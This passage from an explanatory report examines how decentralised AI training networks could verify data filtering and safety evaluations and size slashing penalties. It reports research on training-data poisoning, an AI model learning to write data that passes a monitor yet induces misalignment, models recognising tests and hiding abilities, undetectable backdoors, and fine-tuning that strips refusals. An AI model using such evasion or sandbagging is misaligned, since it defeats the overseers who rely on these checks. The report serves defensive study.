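For 10% extra data, α is 1.1, and 49 checks give a 99% chance of detection. For 0.1% extra, the auditor needs about 4,600 checks for the same chance. In a billion-document dataset, 0.1% is a million documents, so a few hundred poisoned documents would be far harder to find.

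The blueprint estimates that checking that a $100 million run stayed within a limit on computation might cost only $15,000 to $25,000, because a larger model or extra training steps would leave obvious traces. Harmful content hidden in the declared dataset leaves no such traces, so the researchers expect claims about data to need closer to 500 full challenges, which would cost about $7 million.

Gauntlet rewards contributors for using extra data, so a filtering rule would have to either ban extra data or require contributors to commit to every extra document and run it through the same classifier.

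### Private data

A customer who can't publish her data can't use OVIG, and the memorisation tests don't keep data secret either. Choi and colleagues require the trainer to show the validator the data and weights. They suggest doing this on an isolated group of machines that both sides trust, but on a permissionless network the validator may be an anonymous competitor.

If Ana must keep all of her documents secret, she could prove the classifier's results with a zero-knowledge proof. At the speed of zkLLM, a proof system for inference, proving the result of a 100-million-parameter classifier on a 1,000-token document would take about three seconds, assuming that the time scales with the size of the model and the text. One chip would take about 240 days to prove the 6.9 million results needed for the looser rule, but about half a day to prove the 13,800 needed for the stricter one. If Ana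 were willing to show validators a few documents instead, the stricter rule would expose only 0.0014% of a billion-document dataset.

Secrecy would also stop outsiders from spotting documents the classifier overlooked. Ben still has to read the documents to train on them, unless he uses protected hardware that hides them from him.

### Who maintains the classifier?

Somebody has to decide what the classifier should flag, and experts have to label examples for it. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 documents, some of which experts had labelled. They used an existing set of test questions as their target, so they avoided the hardest question, which is where to draw the line between legitimate and dangerous biology. A network that confiscates deposits has to draw that line, because customers will dispute borderline cases.

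The classifier also has to be public for customers to filter their own data and for outsiders to check the result. A malicious customer can then rewrite documents until they pass. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model allowed to practise against a screening monitor could eventually write training data that passed the monitor but still made a small model misaligned.

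A network could make this harder by keeping a second classifier secret until Ana has committed to her dataset. The maintainers would publish its fingerprint beforehand, so they couldn't change the classifier later to favour or punish her. But Ana couldn't have removed the documents it flags, so the network would have to allow a small flagged share and go back to the larger sample. The secret classifier would also work only once, since everyone could practise against it afterwards.

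A simpler option for public data is a list of forbidden terms, like the one in O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter. Such a list gives the same result on every computer. Anyone who found a document with two of the terms could send it to the smart contract with a Merkle proof, and the contract could count the terms without relying on Chen. But the list removes many harmless documents, and a customer can get around it by using different words or another language.

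Any filter will also need updates as researchers discover what it misses. Ana committed to one version, and it would be unfair to slash her for failing one released later. If the maintainers fix a serious gap halfway through a long run, the network must either pay for a model now known to be unsafe or have a rule for stopping the job and compensating Ben for the work he has done.

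## Can payment depend on safety evaluations?

A safety evaluation checks how the finished model behaves, so it can catch a danger missed by a filter, which checks only what goes into the model. Suppose Ana's contract pays only if the model refuses at least 95 of 100 harmful requests. The network must be able to verify that the committed weights earned that score, and there must be some reason to believe that a model with that score is safe. Researchers have made fast progress on proving scores, but even a proven score can be weak evidence of safety.

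### Proving the score

If the weights and the test are both public, Chen can run the 100 requests himself. Rounding is a problem here too, because one changed token can alter everything the model writes after it. Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE) avoids this by using RepOps, the library for repeatable arithmetic. Gensyn says it works on models with up to 72 billion parameters. As Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain in *Introducing REE*, each run produces a receipt that ties the model, prompt and settings to the output, and anyone can repeat the run to check it. Some receipts from older versions of REE can't be reproduced in the current one, so a contract would have to name the version.

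Somebody also has to grade the answers, and developers often use another AI model for this, usually a closed one whose owner can change it without notice. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a grader that others can check. Several providers run the same grading model, and Verde's dispute procedure settles any disagreement. Gensyn released Judge in August 2025 and first used it to settle a game in which AI models bet on the answers to reasoning problems. The announcement gives no cost figures and reports no safety tests. Gensyn has since paused its collaborative training and turned to Delphi, a prediction market it describes as "settled by AI".

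Gensyn's *Building Delphi* acknowledges that the AI judge can still make mistakes. A reproducible grader that mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal will do so on every machine.

People could do the grading instead. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying people, AI models and ordinary programs to vote on whether steps in a model's reasoning are sound and harmless. Voters can lose stake if they vote wrongly. In one worked example, an honest human votes wrongly 30% of the time and loses stake on half of those votes, but still earns money on average.

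### When the weights or the test are secret

If Ana wants to keep the weights secret, Chen can't repeat the test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a zero-knowledge proof could replace his check. The model's owner commits to the weights, runs the test and proves that those weights produced each answer. The owner can then combine the results in a further proof, so outsiders learn only the score. A user who later suspects the owner has swapped the model can demand proof that the committed weights produced a particular answer.

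These proofs were slow even for tiny models, but newer systems can handle large ones. With Sable, proving 1,000 test conversations of 4,096 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost about $64. But Solberg warns that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore most suitable for public weights, which would also let Chen repeat the test with about a fortieth of the computation.

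FlashProve's proofs hide the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. By default, FlashProve proves only the model's most likely next token after a passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice virology question with a one-letter answer. At the speed Solberg reports, proving the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one H100 chip.

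Testing whether a model refuses a request requires checking longer answers. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but Solberg notes that a truncated reply still passes. A contributor could cut "I can't help with that, but in general you would start by..." down to "I can't help with that" and record a refusal. Sable's proofs prevent this because they also cover where the reply ends.

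*Maverick* (2026) instead has the user's own computer check the calculations as the model writes. The paper reports that the computer running the model does no extra work, and that the user stores only 3.3 gigabytes for a 400-gigabyte model. But a contract would still have to rely on the user's report of the result.

Secure hardware can keep both the weights and the test secret. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) loaded a model and three benchmarks into a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. A signed statement tied the score to fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the questions. The environment's limited memory forced them to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. An audit of a compressed copy may therefore miss something about the original. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected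 GPUs to greatly reduce the cost.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used such a GPU to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Google could not see the requests, and the evaluators could not see the weights. The paper reports no safety scores because its purpose was to show that the method works. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing did.

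| System | What it hides | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Weights | 250,000 parameters (language model) | 46 minutes to prove one token |
| Sable | Neither | 32 billion parameters | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Weights | 400 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times the computation of the run itself, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* |
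| *Attestable Audits* | Weights and test | 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU |
| *Double Blind Evals* | Weights and test | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Not measured |

On a permissionless network, secure hardware is better suited to evaluating models than to training them. Contributors have to train on their own machines, where they can tamper with the chips. A test is short, so the network could rent a protected machine in a guarded data centre and have Ben send his weights there. But Covenant-72B's weights take up 144 gigabytes and would not fit on the single 80-gigabyte GPU that Trask and colleagues used in their trial.

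### Why a proven score may mean little

South and colleagues write that a proof of a test result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Paying for the result can make the evaluation less useful. If the 100 harmful requests are public, Ben can train the model to refuse those 100 and deliver a model that still answers other harmful requests.

Test questions already leak into training data without payment as an incentive. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu's team, which found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Schaeffer's team found that leaks inflate scores and that the effect grows with model size.

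A secret test avoids this only while it stays secret. Trask and colleagues used requests that no model had processed, but the people who wrote them or the organisation that held them could still have leaked them. The evaluators also had to accept some proprietary Google code that they couldn't inspect, and Google's own service checked the machine's signed statement. Google and the evaluators had reputations to protect, but on a token network, the keeper of the test might secretly own a contributor's account.

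Ben could also keep submitting models until one passed, as Ana could with datasets. Suppose his model really refuses 90% of harmful requests, and each attempt draws 100 new ones. The chance of at least 95 refusals is about 5.8%. With 27 attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to

1 − (1 − 0.058)^27 ≈ 80%

Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. A network could raise the pass mark after each failed attempt, as well as charging for the failure.

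A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Van der Weij and colleagues had earlier shown that developers could train models to hide dangerous abilities on tests while still doing well on tests of ordinary abilities. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can't help with this, because they would only certify how the model behaved during the test.

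### Paying for the part that can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, teachers paid for their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creativity, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose Dara is willing to spend ten hours making a model safer for a fixed fee. She would need at least 1 extra token to work an eleventh hour, another 2 tokens to work a twelfth, and so on. She can spend her time teaching the model to pass the test or looking for dangers that the test doesn't cover. Both are essential, so let the model's safety be the product of the hours she spends on each.

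With a fixed fee, Dara has no reason to prefer either task. The network asks her to split her time evenly, so she spends 5 hours on each, and safety is 5 × 5 = 25. The network then adds a bonus of 4 tokens for every hour's progress on the test. Dara responds by working 14 hours, all on the test, and safety falls to 14 × 0 = 0.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can work better than any bonus when important parts of a job are hard to measure. This depends on the worker being willing to do some careful work without a bonus, and an anonymous contributor paid a fixed fee might do nothing.

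A network could instead pay a fixed fee for following a procedure that it can check by replay. Holmström and Milgrom also recommended putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A network could do this by paying one group to train the model and another to look for its weaknesses, as Trishool's contributors do. It would still need a way to judge the second group's work.

### An illustration: scoring updates for refusals

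Gauntlet pays contributors for updates that reduce the loss on web text. Suppose its validators also kept a secret set of harmful requests, each with a written refusal, and measured how well the model predicted the refusals. The score for an update could then be

score = fall in loss on web text + w × fall in loss on refusals

where w sets how much refusals matter. This is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Dara trains on ordinary web text, which makes the model slightly less likely to refuse. Emil mixes in some examples of refusals. A new contributor, Gita, trains on nothing else.

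| | Fall in loss on web text | Fall in loss on refusals | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 0.010 | −0.002 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Emil | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Gita | −0.001 | 0.008 | −0.001 | 0.007 | 0.023 |

Changing w changes which contributor earns the most. If w is 3, the network pays most for an update that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Contributors would copy Gita, and the model might start refusing everything. To prevent that, validators would need a third set, made up of harmless requests that sound alarming. XSTest, a public benchmark, includes 250 of these, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Somebody would also have to choose a weight for this set.

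The network could instead reject any update that raises the loss on refusals by more than, say, 0.001. But contributors could stay just below the limit. If the loss rose by 0.0009 every round, it would be 0.9 higher after 1,000 rounds. Validators would therefore have to test the combined model regularly as well as each update.

This scoring would work best for fine-tuning. During pre-training, a model mostly learns to continue web pages and doesn't yet refuse requests consistently, so differences in score between updates might be mostly noise. Covenant-72B's network didn't pay for fine-tuning, so it would have had to start paying for it to use the scoring at that stage.

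The score would also reward a model that refused a direct request for weapon instructions but gave them when the user described the request as fiction. It would not measure whether the model still had the dangerous knowledge, which someone could recover by training away the refusals. A contributor who also ran a validator would know the secret requests.

A contributor who wanted to keep an update secret might prove its score cryptographically. With Liang and colleagues' method, a proof can compare two versions of a model, as this score does. But the method's test texts are public, so contributors could train on the harmful requests in them.

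### Backdoors that testing can't find

Even a secret test that no model recognises could, in theory, miss a deliberately planted backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer could add one that no practical amount of testing would reveal. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks every input for a valid signature and misbehaves only if it finds one. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the clean model.

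Inspecting the weights might reveal the signature check. But for some simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues built another backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in the normal training procedure. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't cover large language models. However, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built a signature-like backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They designed it so that even testers with full access to the weights could not trigger it.

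One response is to remove backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed that this is sometimes possible, but their results cover mathematically simple functions such as polynomials.

Replay offers a more practical defence. Ben can't insert a signature-checker into the weights by hand if he has to show that the declared training produced them. Ana could still plant a backdoor if she chose the random seeds, as customers do under OVIG. To prevent this, the network could take the seeds from a block produced after she has committed to everything else. A safety evaluation would then need evidence about the training as well as the finished model.

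### Who should lose money when a model fails?

In the whole-job setting, the answer depends on who chose the data and methods. If Ben followed Ana's procedure exactly and the model fails, he has done nothing wrong, so Ana should bear the loss and Ben should still get his fee. If Ben made those choices himself, as contributors to Teutonic do, the network can fairly refuse to pay him.

When a model trained in a shared run fails its final test, the result doesn't show which participant caused the failure. The network can then punish everyone, nobody, or whoever it guesses is responsible.

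Holmström studied the problem of joint work in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose 17 contributors share the model's value equally. Checking their work carefully costs each contributor 10 tokens, and each one who doesn't check lowers the model's value by 100 tokens. A contributor who skips the check saves 10 tokens and loses only their share of the lost value, 100/17 ≈ 6 tokens, so nobody checks. Together they save 170 tokens and lose 1,700.

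Holmström proved that no way of dividing the full value among the members of such a team can give them all the right incentive. His remedy was to let some of the money leave the team when the result is poor. A blockchain can do this easily by destroying tokens. If each of the 17 members loses 50 tokens whenever the model fails its test, carelessness saves a member 10 tokens but costs them 50.

But group punishment works badly with strangers. If Dara expects somebody else to be careless, she expects to lose her 50 tokens anyway, so she has no reason to be careful. A saboteur who would gain 1,000 tokens from a backdoor would accept losing 50, and the 16 others would lose 800 between them. If safe models sometimes fail the test, honest people also lose money by chance. They may then leave and be replaced by people who care less about the deposit.

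If the network punishes nobody when a model fails its safety evaluation, contributors can sabotage training without penalty. To assign blame, the network would have to estimate how the model would have turned out without each contributor. Testing every combination of just 17 updates from a single round would mean 2^17 = 131,072 comparisons, and removing an update would also change the training that followed. Two updates could also be harmless separately and dangerous together. Replay can identify anyone who broke the rules, which is a much firmer basis for slashing than these estimates. But if everyone followed the rules and the model still failed, whoever designed the run is at fault.

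### Testing before and after payment

A safety score applies only to the weights that were tested. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. Someone could do the same to Ben's model an hour after the contract paid him.

The fingerprint of the altered weights would no longer match the one in the test result. A user who cared could therefore ask a service to prove that it was running the tested model, using either South and colleagues' proofs or Schnabl and colleagues' signed statements, but a criminal running a private copy would have no reason to ask for proof.

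The network could make its test harder by first fine-tuning the model on dangerous material, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. For a model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, repeating their 300 million tokens of fine-tuning would take about 0.03% of the computation used in the original training. A determined attacker could train for longer, but the network would stop paying for safeguards that fine-tuning on ten examples can remove.

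The timing matters even more when contributors to a shared run hold copies of the model throughout. If Covenant-72B had failed a final test, the network could not have recalled the weights. Regular tests during training would let the network stop paying contributors before the model became more capable. If a run splits the model's layers among contributors, each may hold only part of the model until the end. The network could then run the final test before releasing the full weights, although enough contributors working together could still assemble them.

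In the whole-job setting, the network could keep Ben's stake for several months after paying him and offer part of it to anyone who found a serious failure in the weights he delivered. Others could confirm the finding with reproducible software such as REE. Ben would be responsible only for those original weights, and the search for problems could continue long after the official test. But people can find a harmful request that gets past almost any model's safeguards, so the contract would have to define how serious or how common a failure must be before Ben loses his stake. Otherwise, almost every contributor would eventually lose theirs.

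## How large must the penalty be?

Ben's stake of 300 tokens in Ana's contract was arbitrary. To deter him, the stake must be large enough that he expects to lose more by cheating than he gains. The right size depends on how much he could gain, how likely an audit is to catch him, and how often audits mistakenly reject honest work. Su and colleagues worked out this relationship for OVIG, their protocol for replaying random parts of a training job.

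### The deterrence condition

For a single job, let

- R be the reward for accepted work
- C be the cost of training honestly
- S be the part of that cost that a cheat saves
- V be the private gain, meaning anything else the cheat receives if the network accepts his work, such as a bribe for planting a backdoor
- p be the chance that the audit detects the cheating
- f be the chance that the audit rejects honest work
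- L be the slash, the amount of stake a contributor loses after a rejection.

An honest contributor usually collects the reward but occasionally suffers a false rejection:

honest payoff = (1 − f)R − C − fL

A cheat spends less on training, and collects the reward and the private gain only if the audit misses him:

cheat's payoff = (1 − p)(R + V) − (C − S) − pL

Honesty pays better when the first amount is larger than the second. C appears in both and cancels out, which leaves

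(p − f)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V

and so

L > [S + (1 − p)V] / (p − f) − R

The formula subtracts R because a cheat who fails the audit loses the fee as well as the stake. The formula works only if p is larger than f, because a penalty doesn't encourage honesty if honest people incur it as often as cheats do.

Suppose the reward is $100,000, cheating saves $60,000, and the audit catches half of all cheats. For f, take 0.5%, the value Su and colleagues use. If there is no private gain,

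L > 60,000 / 0.495 − 100,000 ≈ $21,000

Now suppose somebody would pay Ben $10 million for a backdoor:

L > (60,000 + 0.5 × 10,000,000) / 0.495 − 100,000 ≈ $10.1 million

A network can estimate S from the price of renting chips, but it can't observe V, so it would have to guess the largest bribe anyone might offer. The formula also assumes that every contributor wants to make money. Someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake may not care about the deposit.

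Su and colleagues calculated deposits for a much smaller job, in which a contributor fine-tunes one part of Qwen3-4B for a million steps:

| Share of the run audited | Cost of the audit | Required deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | $18.60 | $181 |

Cutting the audit from 5% to 1% saves about $5 but raises the deposit almost fivefold, so more auditing is the better choice for cheap jobs.

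### Making dishonest work unprofitable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, gave up on catching every forged training record, which Fang and colleagues had found nobody yet knows how to guarantee. They required only that cheating should not pay. If a contributor trains a fraction ρ of the job honestly and expects a profit of u(ρ), the scheme has incentive security when

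u(ρ) < u(1) for every ρ below 1

Honest work must also make a profit, so u(1) has to be above zero. Both conditions assume that the validators do their job.

Suppose a training job has 1,000 stages, costs Ben $50,000 to run and pays him $100,000. If he skips 100 stages, he saves $5,000. A validator who replays one random stage has a 10% chance of catching him, so he loses an expected $10,000 in pay. If the validator replays ten stages, Ben passes only about 35% of the time and his expected loss rises to about $65,000. He is better off training honestly even though he has put up no deposit.

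Zhao and colleagues proved this for a harder case in which several contributors race to finish the same job, so that cutting corners also improves the chance of winning. Without a race, and as long as the reward comfortably covers the cost, their theorems guarantee honesty if the number of stages checked, α, satisfies

α ≥ 2 ln(T/β) / κ with no deposit

α > β / (γκ) with a deposit of γ times the reward

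Here T is the number of stages, β is the training cost divided by the reward, and κ is the chance that checking a bad stage exposes it. In the full version of the scheme, κ is one half because of a device for keeping validators honest. With 1,000 stages and a reward of twice the training cost, 31 checks are enough without a deposit. If Ben deposits as much as he stands to earn, two checks are enough.

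The number of checks grows much more slowly than the job, so longer training runs need proportionally less verification. In tests on small image classifiers, each validator replayed 50 of 1,000 stages, which took 6.1% as long as the training. Each job had five validators, so their combined time was about 30% of the training time.

Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, developed the scheme further. They dropped the race, which wastes the losers' work, and assigned each contributor a separate job at random. They also compared profit per hour instead of profit per job, because a contributor who skips half the work can start the next job sooner. They proved that honesty is the most profitable choice if the penalty, as a multiple of the reward for the job, is at least

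γ = (1 − κ)^α / (1 − (1 − κ)^α)

If κ is one half, the penalty must be 1/31 of the reward with five checks, or about $3,200 on a $100,000 job. With ten checks, it falls to about $100.

### A small change that is worth a lot

These penalties are so low because neither paper's formulas include a private gain. Random audits catch laziness well but easily miss brief sabotage, and a private gain can make sabotage worth the risk. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and validators replay ten:

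| | Chance of detection | Cost saved | Private gain | Slash must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben skips 600 intervals | 99.99% | $60,000 | None | Nothing: losing the fee is enough |
| Ben alters one interval | 1% | None | $10 million | $1.98 billion |

The second figure comes from the same formula as before:

L > (0.99 × 10,000,000) / (0.01 − 0.005) − 100,000 ≈ $1.98 billion

This penalty is probably too high. Su and colleagues' formula includes the risk of false rejection only for honest contributors, but a saboteur who trains 999 intervals honestly faces the same risk on those intervals. Including it for both lowers the penalty to about $990 million, which is still almost 10,000 times the fee.

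Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor may profit from corrupting a model. They show that if a validator checks 50 of 1,000 stages, a cheat who corrupts more than about 120 stages has at most a 5% chance of passing. They argue that the model would then be effectively correct, provided that corrupting fewer stages could not do much damage. But Su and colleagues' attack on an image classifier needed only 1% of the steps, which suggests that corrupting fewer stages could do much damage. Zhao and colleagues also suggest checking unusually large updates first, but a saboteur who knows this can keep his updates small.

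### Checking more of the work

The most direct remedy is to raise p. For a saboteur who alters one interval for $10 million, the penalty falls quickly as the audit grows:

| Share of the run audited | Slash must exceed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.98 billion | 3.5% |
| 10% | $95 million | 29.7% |
| 50% | $10 million | About 145% |
| 99% | $1,500 | About 290% |

The first two overheads are Su and colleagues' estimates for a committee of five, and the last two extend the same trend. A network that replayed nearly everything would hardly need deposits but would use almost four times as much computation as unverified training.

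The table also assumes a fixed false rejection rate of 0.5%, although each extra check is another chance to reject honest work. If errors were independent and occurred at OVIG's average rate of 0.055% per interval, an honest contributor would fail a ten-interval audit about 0.5% of the time and a 500-interval audit about 24% of the time. A network that audited this heavily would have to re-examine every rejection before slashing anyone.

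Violations of a filtering rule are easier to deter because checking documents takes much less work than replaying training. Suppose Ana would gain $10 million by hiding 250 poisoned documents among a billion, and validators have a 95% chance of finding at least one and wrongly reject 0.5% of clean datasets. A stake of only about $530,000 would then deter her.

Cheating is harder to deter in shared runs. The formula assumes that a cheat receives V only if he passes the audit, but a harmful update to a shared model may do its damage before anyone can replay it. If nobody can undo the damage, the saboteur keeps V even when the network catches him. With 99% of the work audited, the stake would then have to be about $10 million instead of $1,500.

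### Contributors who cannot pay

Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if he can't pay for the harm he causes. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that such people have too little reason to be careful, because they can't lose more than they own. On a permissionless network, even a rich contributor is judgment-proof beyond his stake, since nobody knows whom to sue. Zhao and colleagues point out that an infinite penalty would solve the problem in theory, but that it would require an infinite stake.

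Large deposits also exclude many people, because few who own a suitable chip have $10 million to spare. Even for those who do, locking up $10.1 million for six months costs about $250,000 if the money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, far more than the $100,000 fee.

Contributors could borrow the stake, as many blockchain operators do, but then the penalty falls on somebody else. *Bringing Slashing to Solana*, a report by Helius, which provides infrastructure for the Solana blockchain, explains that most of the stake behind a typical public operator there belongs to outside investors, so they would take most of the loss if the network slashed it. One proposed remedy is to make operators put up a minimum amount of their own money, which brings back the problem that some people don't have it.

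Insurance has a similar weakness. Several companies already insure stakes on Ethereum, and Keville (2025) describes a slashing guarantee from Blockdaemon, which runs blockchain equipment for investors. A policy that paid out after sabotage would remove the deterrent, so sabotage would have to be excluded. The insurer would then need to distinguish it from an honest error, and a failed replay doesn't show which happened. An insurer that knew Ben's identity could investigate and sue him, but the network would then depend on somebody checking who its contributors are.

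### Harm that appears after the stake has gone

A backdoor may go untriggered for months after the training job. But under Cao and colleagues' design, a contributor can request their deposit at any time and gets it back after "several blocks" if nobody has found misbehaviour. In their worked example, a new block appears about every 35 seconds.

Ordinary blockchains face a milder version of this problem. Helius warns that a Solana operator could break a rule and withdraw before anyone reported it. One remedy under discussion would make investors wait another two to four days for their money. Helius recommends a delay longer than the worst-case time to detect and respond to an offence, but nobody knows how long it might take to find a well-hidden backdoor.

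A long lock-up still helps if people keep looking for backdoors. Suppose the audit has only a 1% chance of catching Ben, but there is a 30% chance that somebody finds his backdoor while his stake is still locked. Even if he has already collected his fee and the bribe, the necessary slash falls from $1.98 billion to about $33 million. But locking up $33 million for six months costs about $800,000 at 5% a year, and honest contributors have to pay that too.

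### Falling tokens and extra accounts

If Ben's stake is in the network's own token, it may lose value just when the network needs it. Suppose that news of a dangerous model makes the token fall by 80%. A $10.1 million stake would then be worth about $2 million, so Ben would have needed to stake about $50 million at the start. He could also bet against the token before the news broke, which would increase his private gain. The network could instead require stakes in a currency whose value doesn't depend on the network's reputation, but that would remove one of the main reasons to hold its token.

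A contributor who secretly controls several accounts, known as Sybil identities, can't avoid the deposit. Cao and colleagues note that every identity needs one, so flooding the network with accounts ties up a lot of money. Extra accounts do protect him in other ways. If the network bans one, he can carry on under another, so the threat of losing future work does little to deter him. If he does ten jobs under one name and is caught once, the network can re-examine the other nine, but if he spreads them across ten names, it can't tell which jobs to re-examine.

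Ben can also use a second account to report himself. If the network gives half of a slashed stake to whoever finds the fault, he can collect that half and halve his penalty. Ethereum limits this by giving the reporter a very small reward and destroying a much larger amount. But a small reward may not attract people willing to spend weeks looking for a backdoor.

### What large penalties do to honest people

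False rejections cost an honest contributor an average of f × (R + L) per job. Suppose Ben spends $80,000 on honest training and earns $100,000, for a profit of $20,000. False rejections cost him an average of about $600 per job if the slash is $21,000, but about $51,000 if it is $10.1 million. With the larger slash, he expects to lose money by working honestly.

A $1.98 billion penalty has an expected cost of $9.9 million per job. For honest work to break even, the network would have to raise his fee from $100,000 to about $10 million, roughly what the saboteur stood to gain. Even at that fee, few people would accept a 0.5% chance of losing almost $2 billion.

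A second review of rejected work would reduce this risk and add little computation, since few jobs would need one. But the review would have to use a new boundary calibrated for Ben's data, because a second replay against the original boundary would probably reject his work again.

The network could also reserve the full penalty for large mismatches and withhold only the fee for small ones. That would spare honest contributors the full penalty for unusual rounding errors, but a saboteur would also know how large a change he could risk.

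### How often networks have slashed

Deposits have been used for longer on ordinary blockchains, where validators propose and vote on new blocks instead of checking AI training. Ethereum has been able to slash validators' deposits since December 2020. Helius lists four offences, each of which consists of signing conflicting messages, such as two different blocks for the same position in the chain. The conflicting signatures prove the fault, so software can confirm it without anyone judging the signer's intentions.

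Slashing on Ethereum is rare. Blockworks' *EigenLayer's biggest risk may be centralization, report suggests* gives an older total of 431 slashed validators and cites a report that attributes most cases to human error. One of the larger incidents since then, on September 10, 2025, involved about 40 validators. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that one of them lost about 0.3 ether, then worth around $1,300. Cryptonewz (2025), which counts 39 validators, reports that the founder of SSV Network, whose software they used, blamed the companies running them. He traced one group of penalties to routine maintenance at the company Ankr.

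A $1,300 penalty may be enough to make a company more careful with its maintenance, but it is thousands of times too small to deter someone from taking a $10 million bribe. eth2book's *Part 2* explains that Ethereum also punishes isolated offences lightly, and punishes severely only when many validators commit offences within a short time. This makes sense for a blockchain, which is in danger only when many validators misbehave together. But one contributor can plant a backdoor in a training run, and under Ethereum's scaling that contributor would receive a light penalty.

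Solana had never slashed a validator when Helius described the network's plans to do so. Its members could in principle punish faults that software can't recognise by agreeing to restart the network without the offender's stake, but they had never done this. In the nearest case, the Solana Foundation voluntarily destroyed 11.36 million of its own tokens in 2020 after complaints that it had lent tokens to traders without disclosing it. The planned automatic system would first penalise validators who sign two blocks for the same position. Helius notes that rules against vaguer offences, such as deliberately producing blocks slowly, are much harder to enforce.

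EigenLayer is closer to what an AI training network would need. It lets people pledge ether they have already staked on Ethereum as a guarantee for other services. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* explains that each service writes its own conditions for slashing, and operators choose whether to accept them. A service could therefore slash an operator for a failed replay or safety test. The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* reports that EigenLayer had more than 190 services when slashing began in 2025, although at least one, mev-commit, chose not to turn it on at first.

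There appears to be no well-documented case of an EigenLayer service slashing an operator since then, although a small slashing could easily have gone unreported. No major network is known to have slashed anyone for a fault that software could not check.

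## Who checks the validators?

Every calculation of Ben's penalty assumed that Chen checks Ben's work. But replaying Ben's training costs Chen money, and on a network where nearly everyone trains honestly, he can approve every job without checking it and almost always be right. Researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma.

### Why honest checking doesn't last

Suppose honest training costs Ben 50 tokens and pays him 100. Cheating saves him those 50 tokens, but he loses his 300-token stake if Chen checks. Chen earns 10 tokens for each verdict, plus a bounty of 20 if he exposes a cheat. Checking costs him 4 tokens.

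| | Chen checks | Chen approves without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ben trains honestly | Ben +50, Chen +6 | Ben +50, Chen +10 |
| Ben cheats | Ben −300, Chen +26 | Ben +100, Chen +10 |

If both start out honest, Chen can gain 4 tokens by skipping the check. Ben can then gain 50 by cheating. Once he does, it is worthwhile for Chen to check again, and Ben then does better by being honest. In every cell of the table, one of them could do better by changing his own behaviour, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium.

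Changing the numbers wouldn't help. Zhao and colleagues proved that honest training and honest checking can't together form an equilibrium if validators report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something. If Ben is honest, an honest check always ends in "success", so Chen can report "success" without checking, collect the same pay and save the cost. A bigger bounty doesn't change this, because there is no cheating to find when Ben is honest.

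Ben and Chen may instead settle into a pattern where Ben sometimes cheats and Chen sometimes checks. If Ben cheats on one job in five, the expected bounty (20 ÷ 5 = 4 tokens) equals the cost of a check, so Chen does equally well whether he checks or not. If Chen checks one job in eight, Ben does equally well whether he cheats or not. At these rates, 17.5% of all jobs are fraudulent and pass.

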